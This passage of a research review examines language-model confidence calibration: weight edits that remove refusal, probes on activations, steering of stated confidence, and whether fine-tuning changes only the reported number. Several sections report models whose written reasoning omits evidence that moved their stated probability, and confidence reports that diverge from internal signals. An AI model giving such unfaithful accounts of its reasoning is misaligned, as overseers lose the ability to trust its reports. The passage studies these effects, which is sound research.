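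Parts of the preregistration also failed. Fafuła planned to count predictions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but these made up at most 0.2% of the total for every version, so the measure was nearly uninformative. The list of uncertainty words should have been final before the run, but Fafuła finalized it afterwards. A much shorter list gave a result in the same direction, so the choice of words is less likely to have created the result. The result still counts as exploratory, as do the longer confessions.

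### Small losses on TruthfulQA and hidden shortcuts

Editing a model's weights to remove refusal seems to slightly lower its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer falsely. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers among those offered. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who introduced this kind of edit in 2024, found that scores fell from 56.4% to 55.0% for Qwen 72B, from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama 3 70B, from 47.1% to 44.7% for Gemma 7B and from 55.4% to 51.9% for Yi 34B. The edits therefore moved between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of probability from true answers to false ones.

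Such a drop could mean that the model lost knowledge or that it became more likely to repeat a common misconception, and the score can't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't measure stated confidence or wording, which could stay the same while the model gives more weight to falsehoods.

A model can pass a calibration test after an edit and still be unreliable. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) found that language models with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) don't necessarily use sounder rules to reach their answers. For example, a model might call a film review positive whenever it contains the word "masterpiece". If this is right 80% of the time and the model assigns these answers 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, but it will still misclassify sarcastic reviews that use the word.

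*Calibration vs Decision Making* examines the same question for unlearning, which alters a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The unlearned models stayed calibrated while relying on shortcuts. An unchanged ECE is therefore poor evidence that an edit has left a model's decision-making intact, especially if the test questions resemble those the shortcut works on. Negated prompts like those in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* are a better test, because a model that has only linked a subject to an answer will get them wrong.

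## Do the stated number, the wording and the model's internal signals agree?

The stated number, the wording and the internal signals often disagree. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right, and these predictions are often better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Some effects of fine-tuning may therefore come from changes in how a model reports confidence, more than from changes in its internal information about whether it is right. The evidence fits this explanation best when the training targets stated confidence. It is less clear that the internal signals amount to self-knowledge, because researchers train the tools that read them on answers already marked right or wrong.

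### Reading confidence with a probe

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers fit w and b on questions with known answers and leave the model itself unchanged.

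Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned for forecasting. The fine-tuned model was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 50%. They also trained probes on two GLM models that had not been fine-tuned for the experiment.

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
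| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probe halved the forecaster's calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as the forecaster's stated confidence did. The stated confidence was too high mainly at the top of the scale, where answers given 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. A fitted correction might fix this without using the model's internal signals, but the forecasting comparison doesn't include one. Sarfati and colleagues did include one on competition mathematics. In a version of Qwen3 8B trained to state its confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

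The forecaster's result is probably slightly overstated. Sarfati and colleagues trained 756 probes, covering every layer, three designs and seven points in the response, and seem to have picked the best by its score on the test questions. They also had an interest in a good result, because they work for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which makes the forecaster.

### Checks against leaked answers

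A probe that reads the model's reasoning might only be detecting a draft answer or probability written there. Sarfati and colleagues cut off the GLM models' responses before the final answer, but GLM-4.7-Flash had often drafted its answer by then. On its 423 responses without a draft, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the difference was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) after they removed responses that gave a probability mid-reasoning. The evidence that the probe ranks answers better than stated confidence is therefore good for GLM-4.5-Air, but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

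Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the method doesn't produce a signal from arbitrary labels. Reasoning length didn't explain GLM-4.5-Air's results. In the 8B forecaster, a probe that read only the prompt, which contains no draft answer, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. It might have been detecting which questions were easier. The forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the news passages in the prompt mentioned the answer, and no more than 33% of the time when they didn't.

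### How much does the written reasoning decide?

To test whether reasoning changes the forecast, Sarfati and colleagues gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. On 302 test questions, its immediate answer matched its most common answer after full reasoning 67% of the time. The confidence it stated with and without reasoning was also strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Full reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after full reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

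Most forecasts therefore seem to be largely settled before the model writes any reasoning. Using a simple classifier to skip the reasoning when the immediate answer looked settled reduced the generated text by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The reasoning may also not show which evidence affected the stated probability. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8B forecaster's prompt, 1,303 times in all. The stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs with the same prompt.

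Some of these cases may be due to chance, because each probability was an average over only three runs. If single forecasts had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, random variation alone would push 35% of the comparisons past the 5-point threshold, which is the share that passed it. In cases due to chance, removing the article didn't affect the forecast, so the reasoning had no effect to mention. The measure of change in the reasoning is also crude, because it compares words and characters instead of meaning.

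The model mentioned misleading evidence much more often. When the researchers added a false article, the model adopted its claim and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. Across both experiments, a probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same. In these tests, the internal signal and the stated number mostly agreed, but the written explanation differed from them.

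### Steering stated confidence towards accuracy

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it is running:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The direction v represents a property, and α sets how strongly to add it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a direction for stated confidence. They asked models to rate their confidence on the same questions under 11 sets of instructions, some of which told the models to assume they were probably wrong. They then subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. Adding this difference to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on mathematics questions raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

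They also trained a probe to predict how often a model would answer each question correctly over 50 attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction that predicted stated confidence. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

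This number alone is weak evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine near zero. Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. For example, if two thermometers hang side by side and one probe reads only the first while another reads only the second, the probes' directions are perpendicular but their readings agree.

Miao and Ungar's follow-up tests mostly rule this out. When they used ten directions for accuracy to predict stated confidence, or the reverse, they could explain at most 5.6% of the variation. But we would expect this if the model's stated confidence hardly depends on its accuracy, so the geometry is more a description of the mismatch than an explanation. The more informative finding is that accuracy can be predicted well from the activations, but the stated number doesn't reflect that prediction.

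To close the gap, Miao and Ungar used the probe's prediction for each question as a target and chose the α that should make the model state it. On mathematics questions, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The results show that steering can control stated confidence precisely, but not that calibration requires it, because one could print the probe's prediction directly. The probe had learned from correct answers to similar questions, and each steered confidence was an average of 50 statements.

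Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When a prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy were strongly opposed, with a cosine of −0.63. When a prompt asked only for confidence, the same method gave a cosine of up to +0.26. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the request for a solution may have.

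### A few components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They asked Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then asked how confident the models were in their answers. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and asked for the confidence again. They selected cases where this sharply lowered the stated confidence and traced which components had made high numbers more likely.

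Most of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones came from a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. The components were largely the same across three different quizzes.

In these cases, whether a replacement answer was correct hardly affected Qwen's confidence. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen wrongly answered "architect". Replacing this with the correct answer, "politician", lowered confidence, but on average, wrong replacements such as "priest" and even absurd ones such as "board game" lowered it almost as much. Qwen seems to have been confident in these answers because it had chosen them. For other errors, the correct answer raised confidence, and a different set of components was responsible.

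Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence. The best setting lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 on PopQA, a quiz about mostly obscure facts, and from 0.281 to 0.188 on MMLU. Much of this improvement comes from lower confidence across all answers. On MMLU, where Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, the steered model's best Brier score was 0.263. Stating 62.5% for every answer would have scored better, at 0.234. Platt scaling also gave a lower ECE than steering in all four reported comparisons, so the experiment is more useful for locating overconfidence than for correcting it.

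### A direction for words of doubt

Changing a model's activations can also change how hesitant its wording is. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared activations on questions that models answered with a lot of doubt and questions they answered with little. Adding the average difference to the activations made three models' answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The difference calculated from one quiz also worked on two others.

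The amount of doubt in the wording often didn't match how much the meaning of the answers varied between samples. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and was only 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals explain part of the mismatch. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt, but its answers all mean the same thing, so they count as consistent. Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions.

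Ji and colleagues steered the wording of answers so that the uncertainty expressed matched how much the answers varied in meaning. Confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of Llama's responses. About two-thirds of this drop came from giving fewer wrong answers, as refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Only 3.4 points came from hedging wrong answers. Correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%.

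None of these studies tested whether the direction for doubt words is the same as the direction for stated numbers. The refusal-removal study suggests they are at least partly separate, since doubt words became rarer in both edited models but stated confidence rose clearly in only one.

### Internal, stated and perceived confidence in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues compared four signals in 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Answer probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, then how confident the wording sounds to people. Stated percentages were the worst. Some models stated less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

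Which signal is best calibrated depends on the task. When questions had no answer options, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for wording. Without options, token probabilities also reflect how predictable the phrasing is, so they are a poorer guide to whether the answer is right. Asking for a hedged answer can also make the answer probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 with a plain prompt but 0.28 when the prompt also asked for hedging.

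English was better calibrated than every other language except French, where the difference wasn't significant. Japanese speakers also perceived less confidence in phrases meant to convey high certainty than speakers of the other languages did. The readers may not be the only cause, because the phrases differed between languages and a commercial model had written them. To score the models' own wording, Terranova and colleagues matched it to the most similar phrases that people had rated, which adds some error.

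Instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated numbers and wording. It generally worsened the calibration of answer probabilities and repeated samples, but made them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore keep or gain information about its accuracy while its probabilities become less reliable.

### Does fine-tuning mostly change the report?

If fine-tuning mainly changes how confidence is reported, internal signals of accuracy should survive it. Several experiments point that way.

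Guo and colleagues compared the same model before and after rewarding it for calibrated stated confidence. Its internal representations stayed very similar in every layer, and its output probabilities changed most at the digits of the confidence number. Before training, the model usually stated high confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. Afterwards, it stated low confidence for many wrong answers, and the share of errors stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. But the similarity of the representations doesn't prove that the model already had the information it later reported, because a small change could have added it.

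Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested ordinary tuning in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to recognize true statements, such as which country a city is in. Without retraining, these probes were about as accurate on the tuned version as probes trained on it directly, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 points. Miao and Ungar found that the confidence direction carries over too. Subtracting the base model's direction lowered the tuned Llama's stated confidence from 88% to 11%. But recognizing true statements is different from predicting a model's own errors. Du and colleagues also couldn't explain why tuned models are more confident, as they found that neurons known to regulate confidence were largely unchanged.

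Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics test comes closest to measuring the internal signal and the output together. They ran it on Qwen3 8B before and after training with DCPO, which rewards correct answers and calibrated confidence separately.

| Signal | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Token probabilities | 0.752 | 0.865 |

The token probabilities improved about three times as much as the probe, as one would expect if training had brought out information already in the model. However, the two versions of the model received different prompts, the researchers trained a new probe for each, and the trained model had already seen some of the problems used to train its probe.

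The explanation works less well if "report" means only the number a model writes, because tuning also changes answer probabilities and sometimes reduces the information in them. In the experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts it already knew, the answer probabilities were less useful for identifying errors than they were after training on unknown facts. A probe might have recovered the lost information, but the experiment didn't include one.

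### What a probe learns from its labels

The success of probes has another possible explanation. A probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it may learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong, even if the model makes no use of that information. For example, it could learn that the model usually fails at long multiplication and give low confidence to such problems. The separate classifier in the RLCR study, which identified errors in mathematics better than RLCR did, may have worked this way.

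The best evidence for this view is *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026). They fine-tuned ten models, each with a probe, to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. The untrained models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of training.

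On less familiar topics, though, the predictions mostly followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured one option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5 9B on new medical topics, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model kept choosing the same wrong answer, the prediction was often far too high. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. The model learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. It learned to follow accuracy later and could do so only on questions similar to the training data, which suggests that this ability came from the labels.

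Probes may still detect something real. Consistency is a property of the model, and it helps to predict errors on unfamiliar questions, though it can't reveal the errors a model makes every time. Yax and colleagues also changed the models' weights during training, so their method could learn more from the labels than a probe on an unchanged model could.

Simple controls don't rule out that a probe is detecting how hard a question is. Shuffling the labels shows that the probe needs real information, but that information could be the question's difficulty. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested whether word frequencies and text length could replace a probe. These features predicted outcomes, such as whether a model would change its answer, only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56 to 0.59). Crude text cues are therefore an unlikely explanation for the probe's performance,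 but it could still recognize hard questions by their meaning.

Steering is a stronger test because it can show whether the model uses the information. Du and colleagues could switch models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" by steering along the truth direction, so that direction affects what the model says. Miao and Ungar did the same for stated confidence but not for the direction that predicts accuracy. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a step in the model's reasoning had been corrupted, but the model didn't seem to use that information when stating its confidence, which mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

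Teaching a model to report its consistency doesn't fully separate the two views either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how many of its ten sampled answers were correct. The preregistered version failed, but after the researchers removed a filter on the training examples, the stated numbers distinguished right from wrong answers on new questions. Counting correct samples requires an answer key, though, so the model may have learned about question difficulty from the labels.

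A better test would be to train a probe on a base model and apply it unchanged to each fine-tuned version, using topics that were not in the probe's training data. A second probe, using a different model's activations on the same questions, would show how well question difficulty alone predicts accuracy. If the first probe still predicted accuracy better than the second while stated confidence changed, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had altered how the model reports its confidence and left its information about its own accuracy intact.
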